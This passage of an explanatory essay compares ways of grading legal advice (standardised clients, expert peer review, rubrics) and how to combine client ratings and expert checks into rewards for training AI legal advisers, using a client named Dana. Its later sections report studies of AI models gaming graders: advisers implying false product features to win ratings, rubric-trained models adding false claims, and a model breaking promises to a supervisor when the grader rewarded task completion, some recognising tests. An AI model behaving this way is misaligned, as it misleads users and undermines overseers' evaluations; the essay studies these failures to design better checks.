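| C | The student's written note of the interview | Tutor only | 6 |

The items in part A included whether the student listened, summarised the client's situation accurately and spoke in a way the client understood. Written examples described the behaviour that deserved a score of 1, 3 or 5.

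Part B gave the clients a small role in judging legal competence. Lawyers decided beforehand which facts mattered, and the clients only had to report whether the student had asked for them. A client who doesn't know why the size of an estate matters can still remember whether the student asked about it.

Training brought the clients' scores closer to those of the school's staff. When the nine clients graded a video of a weak interview, their scores ranged from 17 to 29 out of 40, while the staff had given it 15. In the last practice interview, the clients' average and the staff's score were both 30. The interviews differed, so some of the improvement may have come from easier cases.

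### How closely clients and tutors agreed

In the 2006 trial, clients' and tutors' scores correlated at 0.15 to 0.37 on the eight communication items and at 0.42 to 0.71 on the seven factual items. They agreed much more about whether a student had asked a question than about how well the student had listened.

Barton and colleagues also converted the scores into three grades: merit, competent and not yet competent. Because most students were competent, a client and a tutor would often have given the same grade by luck. Kappa is a measure that allows for this:

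kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement)/(1 - chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means two graders agree no more often than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means they always agree. The last two columns below are derived from the grade totals that Barton and colleagues published.

| What client and tutor graded | Same grade | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication (part A) | 66% | 59% | 0.16 |
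| Factual checklist (part B) | 64% | 40% | 0.40 |
| Both parts together | 70% | 61% | 0.24 |

Barton and colleagues concluded that the clients' assessments were as valid and reliable as the tutors', and the school let clients decide most of the grade. The agreement between clients and tutors on communication only weakly supports this. A client who called every student competent would have matched the tutor's grade 79% of the time. Tutors failed 39 students on communication, and clients failed only 12 of them.

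But the tutors, rather than the clients, may have been wrong. A member of staff re-marked the 18 interviews that tutors had failed overall and passed eight of them. In another interview, the client had failed the student on communication but the tutor had given a merit. Six of the seven other standardised clients who watched the video also failed the student. The original tutor watched it again and called it "one of the best interviews I've seen", while the other tutors gave it a bare pass on average.

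On some items, a client's disagreement with the tutor is hardly a fault. If a client says she didn't understand the student, a lawyer watching the video can't correct her. Kappa treats this kind of disagreement the same as carelessness. A better test of the clients' reliability would be to have the same student interview several of them, but in the 2006 trial each student saw only one.

Standardised clients seem more discriminating than real ones. When Barton and colleagues surveyed 61 clients of law school clinics, 46 gave the highest possible score for wanting the same lawyer again. The standardised clients gave a merit for communication to 14% of students and failed another 14%. But practice may make them less like real clients. The nine standardised clients conducted about 29 interviews each, all on wills and estates, and by the end they probably understood terms that would have puzzled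 a newcomer. Barton and colleagues warned of this and wanted the training to stress how a first-time client would feel.

### How experts review a file

The Legal Aid Agency, which replaced the Legal Services Commission, uses expert review to check the work it pays for in England and Wales. Its *Independent Peer Review Process Document* (2026) reports more than 6,600 reviews since 2005. The agency says that the reviewers practise in the area of law they assess and that all hold one of the top two ratings for their own work.

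A reviewer normally reads 12 of a firm's closed files, which the Agency picks at random. The reviewer doesn't know why the Agency chose that firm. For each file, the reviewer considers what information the lawyer obtained, what advice they gave and what they did next. The reviewer then marks the file from 1 (excellence) to 5 (failure in performance), with 3 as threshold competence. The review takes up to 14 hours, including a written report.

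The firm also gets an overall rating on the same scale, based on professional judgement rather than an average. Good work on some files doesn't necessarily make up for poor work on others. That seems right for legal advice, since a client who has missed a deadline gains nothing from the excellent service another client received.

The mark sheet in the Legal Aid Agency's *Peer Review Housing Criteria* (2026) has 26 questions besides the overall mark. One is "How legally correct was the advice given?", and another is whether the adviser's work prejudiced the client in any way. Sherr and Paterson's *Professional Competence, Peer Review and Quality Assurance* recommends about twenty criteria, a figure based on trial and error. With a longer list, reviewers have time for fewer files and may mark less consistently. The University of Strathclyde's *The Peer Review Process* sets a limit of about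 30 criteria.

The Agency relies on research by government statisticians for its claim that 12 files give at least 97.5% confidence in a firm's rating. That research was about how many files to read, so it can't show that a second reviewer would give the same rating. And if one in ten of a firm's files contains a serious error, a random sample of 12 will miss all of those files about 28% of the time.

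### How often reviewers agree

In Scotland, two reviewers independently marked some of the same files. Sherr and Paterson report that, in a preliminary check, the two gave the same overall score in two thirds of cases and agreed on whether the file should pass in more than 85%.

The 85% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because reviewers failed only about 10% of files. Two reviewers who each failed 10% at random would agree on 82%. This comparison is rough, since the files marked twice may have had a different failure rate, but it suggests that agreement about which files were bad was much weaker than 85% implies. The two-thirds agreement on the full scale may be more informative, though Sherr and Paterson don't give the figures needed to calculate kappa.

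Some of the disagreement had simple causes. In an earlier Scottish pilot on criminal cases, one of two reviewers failed many more files than the other. When a file didn't mention something the lawyer should have done, one reviewer recorded that she couldn't tell, while the other usually gave a pass unless something suggested a problem. They also had different ideas of the pass mark. Once they agreed on both points, their marking became much more uniform.

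Regular feedback also helped in the larger programme for civil cases. After six months, only eight of the 17 reviewers had a failure rate within four percentage points of the group average. After three years, 14 of the remaining 16 did. But reviewers with similar failure rates might still fail different files.

In the English pilot, Moorhead and colleagues had a second reviewer mark about a quarter of the files. The Agency's current process has no routine second marking. A senior reviewer or independent expert checks some reports, mainly to see whether the comments support the rating, and compares reviewers' ratings with those of their colleagues. The people who validate the final decision don't see the files, so they could easily miss an error of law that the reviewer missed.

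A firm can challenge a failing rating. In figures from 2006, 15 of 86 challenges led to a higher rating and none to a lower one, so reviewers sometimes changed their minds when the lawyer explained the file. This 17% success rate can't be applied to all ratings, because firms presumably challenge the ones they have the best chance of changing.

### Dana's question on a two-part score sheet

A score sheet for one legal question could combine the Glasgow form with the Agency's criteria. A test client playing Dana would complete the Glasgow form immediately after the consultation, before anyone told her whether the advice was right. An employment lawyer would apply the Agency's criteria to a transcript, without seeing her scores.

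| Item | Who answers | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| I felt that the adviser listened to me | Client | 1 to 5 |
| I understood what the adviser told me | Client | 1 to 5 |
| Did the adviser ask when your job ended? | Client | Yes or no |
| What will you do next, and by what date? | Client | In her own words |
| Did the adviser give the correct time limit? | Expert | Yes or no |
| Does the client's plan meet that limit? | Expert | Yes or no |
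| How well did the advice fit the client's facts? | Expert | 1 to 5 |
| Could following the advice harm the client's position? | Expert | Yes or no, with a reason |

The question about Dana's plan needs both Dana and the lawyer, because she can say what she intends to do but only the lawyer can judge whether it will work. Her answer would reveal if correct advice had left her believing the wrong date, which a lawyer reading the transcript might not notice.

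Dana doesn't judge the adviser's competence on the sheet, because her judgement, like those of Hill's clients, might mostly reflect how well the adviser communicated. The lawyer gives no opinion on whether Dana felt heard. The Agency's reviewers do grade communication, but they can judge only what the lawyer wrote down.

Real clients could fill in a similar form. Sherr's *The Value of Experience in Legal Competence* reports on 143 videotaped first interviews between solicitors and real clients. Experts scored the solicitors on 13 tasks, 19 techniques and the information that emerged, while clients gave their views on separate forms. But nobody knows all the facts of a real client's case in advance, so the expert can't be sure what the solicitor failed to discover.

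### Test clients and rubrics for AI models

An AI model can take the same test. A lawyer writes Dana's story and an answer key, and decides which facts Dana will reveal only if the model asks. A person or another AI model then plays Dana. Checking the answer takes little legal skill because the correct deadline is already on the key, as with part B of the Glasgow form.

A simulated client can make the test too easy by describing the case too well. In *LexPilot*, law students left out fewer important details than other students did. An AI model playing Dana may be more like the law students unless its script makes it forget things, ramble or misunderstand a question.

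Answer keys also go out of date. A key for testing advice on rent arrears, for example, would have needed updating when ground 8 changed in May 2026. The Legal Aid Agency's reviewers have the same problem. The Agency revised its criteria in August 2026, and its *Updated Peer Review Quality Guides and Criteria Sheets* (2026) explained that a reviewer may need two mark sheets for one firm, to judge older work by the standard of its time. A key for an AI test likewise needs to state the date and jurisdiction it applies to.

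Rubrics are useful for the many legal questions that have no single correct answer. For *HealthBench* (2025), Arora and colleagues at OpenAI had 262 doctors write a total of 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion adds or subtracts points, and an answer's score is its total divided by the most points it could have earned.

An answer to Dana might earn 10 points for the correct deadline, 5 for asking when she was dismissed and 5 for explaining the first step, and lose 10 for giving a deadline that is too late. A curt answer that contains only the correct deadline would score 10 out of 20. A warm answer that asks for the date and explains the first step, but says she has six months, would score zero.

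Akyürek and colleagues at Scale AI applied the method to law and finance in *PRBench* (2025), with 182 professionals, 1,100 questions and 19,356 criteria. On the harder questions, the best models scored 37% in law and 39% in finance. The best *HealthBench* score at its release was 60%. The models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than the 2025 models that produced these results.

A score also depends heavily on how a benchmark combines its criteria. Legal Research Bench, where the best result was 55%, requires an answer to meet every criterion. Suppose each question had ten criteria and a model met each one 94% of the time, independently of the others. The model would score 94% if each criterion earned equal credit, but only 54% if an answer had to meet all ten. For a client, the stricter rule is fairer if every criterion is essential, but too harsh if some are merely desirable.

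### Ratings after the consequences are known

Another way to help clients judge advice is to ask for their rating after they have seen what it led to. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS*, using AI advisers that helped people choose products, restaurants and online courses. For example, an adviser can get a good rating in the shop by implying that a television has a feature the customer needs, but the customer finds out at home that the feature is missing.

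Liang and colleagues compared training on ratings given straight after a conversation with training on hindsight ratings, given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the chosen product had the required feature. AI models played the customers during training. Training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied but left them worse off, because the adviser learned to make things sound better than they were. Training on hindsight ratings made the advisers more truthful and more useful, and people in a later evaluation also did better with them.

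Legal advice is harder to judge in hindsight than a television. If Dana files her claim in the fifth month and her employer pays anyway, the wrong advice will look good. Showing her several simulated outcomes would help, because the tribunal would reject the late claim in most of them. Simulation is also faster, since a real outcome may take years.

But someone has to simulate the tribunal. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight can help even when the AI model predicts the outcomes itself, since a model with correct information about the television's missing feature no longer earns a higher reward by hiding it. This helps less when the model's information is wrong. If the model wrongly puts the limit at six months, it will probably simulate a tribunal that accepts Dana's claim, and she will give it five stars again. The simulation needs the correct rule from a lawyer or another reliable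 source.

### What experts reward besides correctness

Experts can share some of the weaknesses of lay raters. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, 75 lawyers and law students assessed legal documents for correctness and language quality. They marked down documents labelled as AI-written, preferred longer documents, and commented more on language than on correctness.

An expert's mark for "quality" could easily depend a good deal on length and polish, and a model trained on such marks would learn to produce both. But these findings don't prove that the lawyers cared more about style than law. A longer document may include something the shorter one omits, and a clumsy sentence is easier to comment on than a sound argument.

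Hiding who wrote each answer and matching answers for length, as Stone and colleagues did, addresses some of this, although reviewers may still recognise a model's style. Separate marks for correctness and language may also help, unless a halo effect causes one mark to influence the other. Asking the expert to name the rule that makes an answer wrong is a stronger safeguard, because an expert who only dislikes the writing will have no rule to cite.

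Using more experts reduces random mistakes. If three reviewers each judge 85% of answers correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is right about 94% of the time, though any bias they share remains. Where the law is unsettled, a majority vote can also hide a real disagreement, and a good adviser would tell the client that lawyers differ.

Three reviewers also cost three times as much as one. The Agency's reviewers may spend up to 14 hours on 12 files, or 70 minutes on each. An AI model's answer is much shorter than a file, but even if a lawyer reviewed each one in 15 minutes, 10,000 answers would take 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Standardised clients are cheaper, and Barton and colleagues expected them to save the school money compared with paying tutors to watch videos.

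AI graders are cheaper still, and *HealthBench* uses one to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. Arora and colleagues found that its verdicts matched doctors' verdicts about as well as a typical doctor's did. This is encouraging for narrow criteria, but the doctors often disagreed among themselves. An AI grader that repeats the same mistake across thousands of answers can also do more damage in training than a doctor whose mistakes vary.

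A grader that follows a rubric perfectly can still miss an error that the rubric's writers didn't foresee. Suppose a model gives Dana the right deadline but falsely adds that she must pay a large fee to file. Dana may give up her claim, yet if no criterion mentions fees, the answer still gets full marks. A lawyer reading the whole answer would probably notice the error. The overall mark on the Agency's sheet is vague, but it lets the reviewer record a problem that none of the 26 questions covers.

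### When the model knows more than the reviewer

All of these designs assume that the expert knows better than the adviser. That was reasonable when specialists graded advice from people working outside their field, but it is less safe with current AI models. In Vals AI's test, the AI products were more accurate on average than the lawyers. If a lawyer with that record graded an AI model's answers from memory, and their mistakes were unrelated, the model would usually be right when the two disagreed and only one was correct. In those cases, the lawyer would mark down more correct answers than wrong ones, and training on the marks would make the model worse.

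*HealthBench* contains an early sign of this problem. Doctors could improve on the answers they saw from September 2024 models, but not on those from April 2025 models. The doctors' criteria were still useful for comparing models, but a doctor who can't improve an answer may also struggle to say what is wrong with it.

However, checking an answer is often easier than writing one. A lawyer who has forgotten the time limit can look it up in a few minutes, and a model can speed this up by quoting the statute and section number. The reviewer should therefore work with the sources open and be allowed to answer "I don't know". The Scottish reviewers had a mark for cases they couldn't assess, and too many of those marks could fail a file. When a reviewer gives that mark to an AI answer, the question might instead be referred to a specialist.

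Omissions are harder to check. If the model fails to mention that Dana may also have a discrimination claim, there is no quotation to check, so a reviewer who hasn't thought of the claim either won't notice. A second model could search for missing points, and the lawyer could then check each one against the law. This would use the lawyer's time on specific points, but an answer with an omission that both models and the lawyer overlooked would still earn full marks.

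## Combining client ratings and expert checks in one reward

A score sheet can list a client's ratings for manner separately from an expert's verdict on the law, but training an AI model requires a single reward for each answer. The developer therefore has to decide how far a good manner can make up for poor legal advice.

### Adding the two scores

The simplest method is a weighted sum:

reward = manner score + w × check

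The check is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, and w sets how much correctness counts. In the two-answer example, clients rated the warm answer with the wrong deadline 0.44 higher than the curt, correct one. If the checks are perfect, only the correct answer receives w, so it scores higher overall whenever w is above 0.44.

Suppose instead that the check gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, on correct and wrong answers alike. The correct answer then earns w in 80% of cases and the wrong one in 20%, an average advantage of 0.6w. The weight must therefore exceed 0.44/0.6, or about 0.74 using the unrounded gap. If the check erred half the time, both answers would earn w equally often, so no weight would be large enough.

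If the weight is only slightly above the minimum, the trained model still makes many errors. With w = 1, the same 20% error rate and fairly strong training (β = 0.1), it would give the wrong answer 17% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for w = 2.

The weight needed also depends on the question. If Dana asks in the fifth month, raters may take a point off the curt answer for its bad news, which would increase the warm answer's lead to 1.14. The weight would then have to exceed 1.14 if the checks are perfect, or 1.9 if 20% of them are wrong. A developer who chose the weight using questions with welcome answers would set it too low for Dana's question.

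### Making correctness a condition

A gate is a rule that an answer must pass a correctness check before ratings of its manner count. If manner runs from 0 to 1, one version is:

reward = check × (1 + manner)

An answer that fails earns 0, and one that passes earns between 1 and 2. The 1 in the formula matters if raters can give negative marks for manner. Without it, a blunt but correct answer could score below zero, and the model would score higher by getting the law wrong.

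A gate works better than a sum when the correct answer is bad news. Every answer that passes the expert check tells Dana that she is probably too late, so raters are comparing ways of breaking the news. Their dislike of the news itself cancels out, and the developer doesn't need to know how strong it is. However, a vague answer, such as one saying that tribunals can be flexible, might pass a lenient check and also please raters. The score sheet's question about Dana's plan would help to identify such an answer.

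Imperfect checks weaken a gate considerably. Suppose the model gives the curt correct answer and the warm wrong one equally often, and the check again errs 20% of the time. The developer draws seven answers, discards those that fail and shows the user the warmest of the rest. Each draw has a 10% chance of being a wrong answer that passes, so the user has a 52% chance (1 - 0.9^7) of seeing one. That is better than the 99% without a gate, but it rises to 88% with 20 draws. A weighted sum with w = 1 gives almost the same result, because every answer that passes outscores every answer that fails, and the warmest answer that passes scores highest.

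The calculation assumes that the check errs independently on each draw. A check based on the wrong rule would pass the six-month answer every time, so neither a gate nor a larger weight would help on that question.

### When an answer is partly right

Legal advice is often incomplete rather than right or wrong. The table marks four invented answers to Dana from 0 to 1 for correctness and from 0 to 1 for manner. The sum adds the two marks. The gate awards 1 plus the manner mark only if the correctness mark is at least 0.8. The product multiplies the correctness mark by 1 plus the manner mark.

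| Answer | Correctness | Manner | Sum | Gate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt, complete | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Warm, omits a minor point | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Warm, omits the first step | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Warm, wrong deadline | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.8 |

The sum ranks the answer with the wrong deadline above the curt, complete one. The gate avoids this, but it gives the same reward to an answer that omits the first step and one that could lose Dana her claim, so the model learns nothing from the difference. The product gives those two answers different rewards, but it also ranks the warm answer without a first step above the curt, complete one, which a lawyer might dispute.

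Developers already multiply rewards in this way where software can check the answer. *StructReward* (2026), which covers reasoning about images as well as text, multiplies the credit for good intermediate steps by whether the final answer is correct, so good steps can't compensate for a wrong answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) replaces a sum with a smoother gate that multiplies the secondary scores by 0 when the answer is wrong, 0.31 when half right and 0.73 when fully right.

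For Dana's question, it would make sense to put the deadline behind a gate and to grade the rest by degree.

### Separating style from content

These formulas need separate scores for manner and correctness, but most preference data records only which answer a person chose. *ODIN* (2024) was an early attempt to derive separate scores from such data. Its reward model had two outputs, trained so that their sum predicted the raters' choices. Training also pushed one output to correlate with the answer's length and the other to be unrelated to it. The researchers then discarded the length output and trained an AI model on the other.

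The ordinary reward model predicted the raters' choice 87% of the time when they preferred the longer answer, but only 39% when they preferred the shorter one. With *ODIN* the figures were 82% and 45%, and overall accuracy fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight college students compared answers of similar length and preferred those from models trained with *ODIN*. Scores on knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed, so the gain was mainly in how much people liked the answers.

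Warmth is harder to remove than length because software can't simply count it. Clients also benefit from warmth, so a developer would probably want to keep both outputs and choose a weight for each.

Correcting one fault in a reward can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised a small Llama model for long answers. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, but on trivia questions without answer options it fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty caused no such change. An AI legal adviser that changed in the same way would give shorter, more confident answers that were more often wrong.

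Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a real correction from one that only moves the fault elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known. The developer therefore has to examine what the trained model writes. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to show that it had worked without side effects.

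In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) built three separate rewards for Chinese legal answers, covering style, legal elements (the parties, facts, statutes and decision) and the chain of reasoning. After initial training on examples, their model averaged 60.6 on five legal tasks. Further training on the elements reward raised this to 66.7, whereas a reward for the final answer alone raised it only to 60.9. This suggests that a legal check should look at the grounds for a conclusion as well as the conclusion.

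Cai and colleagues also merged the three reward models into one by adding up the changes that training had made to each. The merged model picked the better-styled answer 70% of the time, compared with 82% for the separate style model. It was also worse at picking well-reasoned answers, though about as good on legal elements. Merging models is different from adding their scores, but these results are a reason to keep the scores separate until the last step.

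*LexReward* defines style as resemblance to Chinese court judgments, which has little to do with whether a client feels heard. No clients rated the answers. The team also trained on each reward separately, so the results don't show what happens when style and correctness conflict.

### Rubrics as training rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics from a way of testing models into a way of training them. One of their methods is a weighted sum with a term for each criterion:

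reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

They gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose the rubric for Dana lists the correct deadline as essential, asking when she was dismissed and explaining the first step as important, and a kind tone as optional. A warm answer that meets every criterion except the deadline scores 1.7/2.7, or 0.63, while a curt answer that gives only the correct deadline scores 1/2.7, or 0.37. An answer can therefore miss an essential criterion and still score higher than one that meets it.

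Gunjal and colleagues also used criteria for avoiding common pitfalls, with a weight of 0.9. Adding a criterion against giving too late a deadline would put the curt answer ahead, 0.53 to 0.47.

In their most relevant experiment, they trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on medical questions and tested it on 1,000 *HealthBench* conversations. The reward for each answer was a single mark from an AI grader.

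| What the AI grader had besides the question and answer | *HealthBench* score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by AI without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by AI from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |

Much of the gain came from giving the grader a reference answer, and the rubric added less. *HealthBench* also scores answers with rubrics, which probably favours models trained on them. In the main experiments, a single mark from a grader given the rubric worked better overall than adding up the criteria, and Gunjal and colleagues warn that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle". The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a method that uses automatic checks for questions with a definite answer and rubrics for open ones, and this combination did better than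 either part alone.

A direct comparison of sums and gates comes from Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. They used AI models to identify which criteria in a rubric depend on others, as explaining how to file in time depends on knowing the deadline. Their hard gate removes credit for a criterion if its prerequisite fails. Their soft gate reduces the credit according to how likely the prerequisite is to hold:

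credit = p × (d + (1 - d) × k)

Here p is the AI grader's estimated probability that the answer meets the criterion, d is its estimated probability that the prerequisite holds, and k is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails, set at 0.2 for a strong dependency. Suppose the grader gives a 90% probability that an answer explains the first step. If it gives a 95% probability that the deadline is right, the credit is 0.86. If that second probability is only 20%, the credit falls to 0.32.

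| Model and test | Sum | Hard gate | Soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 56.7 | 54.6 | 62.9 |
| Qwen, legal | 68.4 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama, medical | 54.1 | 53.0 | 62.5 |
| Llama, legal | 69.5 | 66.7 | 76.9 |

The hard gate did worse than the plain sum every time. Lv and colleagues think this is because graders make mistakes, and one wrongly failed prerequisite wipes out credit the answer deserved. In 300 cases labelled by people, the hard gate kept only 23% of the deserved credit, while the soft gate kept 65%.

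In a blind comparison, people preferred answers from the soft gate to those from the sum 73% of the time, excluding ties. However, they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, and no lawyer or doctor checked the facts. The gates also linked one criterion to another, so this is only indirect evidence about a gate between an expert's check and a client's rating. The result still suggests that a developer should reserve hard gates for facts that a check rarely gets wrong, such as a date on an answer key.

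Gaps in a rubric can do more harm once a developer trains a model on it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on medical rubrics with a fairly accurate AI grader. Three stronger AI models then compared its answers with those of the original model. They picked the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when given the rubric, but the original model's on 78% when not given it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

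About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something in the answer, and less than 9% was for avoiding something. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The judges were AI models, and doctors might have been less critical. Even so, a rubric for legal advice should give real weight to avoiding false statements of law, although graders would have to check every statement to apply it.

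The problem was worse with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini. All three judges rejected 39% of the medical model's newly earned credit early in training and 65% by the end. With the better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

None of these experiments collected both client ratings and expert verdicts on the same answers, so their gains in accuracy can't be compared with any change in client satisfaction.

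### Correcting an average with an audit sample

An audit sample is a random subset of the client-rated answers that experts also check. Suppose clients approve 800 of 1,000 answers, and experts check a random 100 of the 1,000. The experts find 25 wrong answers that clients approved and 5 correct answers that clients rejected. Client approval therefore overstates correctness by 20 answers in 100, and subtracting 20 percentage points from the 80% approval rate gives a corrected rate of 60%.

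Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for its variance, and the standard error is the square root of that:

√(0.8 × 0.2/1000 + (0.25 + 0.05 - 0.20²)/100) = 0.053

The corrected rate of 60% thus has a standard error of about 5 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 100 expert checks. Collecting ten times as many ratings would hardly reduce it, but increasing the expert checks to 400 would reduce the standard error to about 3 points.

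In this example the ratings add almost nothing. If clients approved 80 of the 100 audited answers, the experts must have found 60 correct, and that figure alone has a standard error of 4.9 points. The ratings would help if they tracked correctness more closely. With 6 answers wrongly approved and 4 wrongly rejected, the correction would have a standard error of 3.4 points, compared with 4.1 for the experts' sample alone. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a newer version of the method that adjusts how much the ratings count, so that poor ratings do less harm.

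The correction is valid only if the checked and unchecked answers come from the same population, as *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains. If staff sent the lawyers only answers that clients complained about, the sample would contain none of the wrong answers that clients liked. Most versions also assume that earlier results don't affect which answers are checked, although newer ones can allow for such effects. The method also treats the experts as right, even where they share a misconception.

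Correcting an average doesn't correct the reward for each answer. The developer now knows that about 40% of the answers are wrong, but doesn't know which ones outside the audit sample. Subtracting 20 points from every reward wouldn't affect training, which depends only on the differences between rewards.

The audit does contain some information about individual answers. If clients approved 80 of the 100 answers, 55 of those 80 were right (69%), compared with 5 of the 20 they rejected (25%). The developer could use 0.69 and 0.25 as rewards, but the 25 wrong answers that clients liked would still get the same reward as the 55 right ones. To separate them, the developer would have to check each answer or train a model to predict experts' verdicts. A hundred verdicts are too few to train a reliable model, and the developer would need a new audit sample to test it.

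An audit sample is therefore most useful for deciding whether to release a model. If a new version raised approval from 80% to 85% but the corrected rate fell from 60% to 45%, anyone relying on ratings alone would choose the worse version.

### Models that learn to please the grader

Any of these designs might teach a model to satisfy the expert or client grading it rather than to give good advice. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) found evidence of this in OpenAI's o3. It studied versions of the model from different stages of one training run, which had focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

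The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish a coding task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise: grader said to reward finishing | Broke the promise: grader said to reward honesty | Difference (points) |
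|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The later version was honest mostly when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The team also tested neutral coding style choices, such as the type of quotation mark. Later versions again sided more often with the grader against users or developers, while their choices between other authorities changed little. In one example the researchers picked, a user asked for an odd number, but stray text showed that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

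These figures come from coding tasks, and a released model would also have had safety training, so they don't show how a legal adviser would behave. But neither a gate nor a weighted sum removes the problem. A model whose goal is to give Dana the right deadline and a model whose goal is to pass the lawyer's check will give the same answer, and earn the same reward, whenever the lawyer is checking. Their answers might differ on questions that nobody checks. Højmark and colleagues argue that training on a wider range of tasks may not be enough, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards will score well on all of them.

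Developers can at least check for the problem by keeping some criteria out of training. If the model's score rises on the training criteria but falls on the hidden ones, it is probably learning the rubric instead of the law. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares graders in a similar way. Every 20 training steps, the training grader and a stronger one from a different model family both mark answers to unfamiliar questions. A growing gap between their marks is a warning.

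Hidden criteria lose their value if the developer keeps using them to choose between versions. If 20 versions are equally good and the hidden test has a standard error of 5 points, the best score will exceed the true quality by about 9 points on average, through luck.

A wrong answer is less likely to pass several different checks than one. In the example with seven draws, the user saw the warm wrong answer 52% of the time. If an answer had to pass two checks whose mistakes were unrelated, that figure would fall to about 13%. But only 64% of correct answers would pass both checks, compared with 80% for one.

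Training changes which errors remain, so developers need a new audit after each round. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by Højmark's team, recommends testing versions during training instead of waiting for the finished model. The team also found that models sometimes recognise such a test and choose the answer they think the testers want.

A random sample of real conversations, taken with users' consent, avoids this difficulty because the model can't tell from the conversation that a lawyer will read it. The lawyer should read it soon, because if the audit reaches Dana's conversation in the second month, someone can still tell her that she has three months to file, not six.
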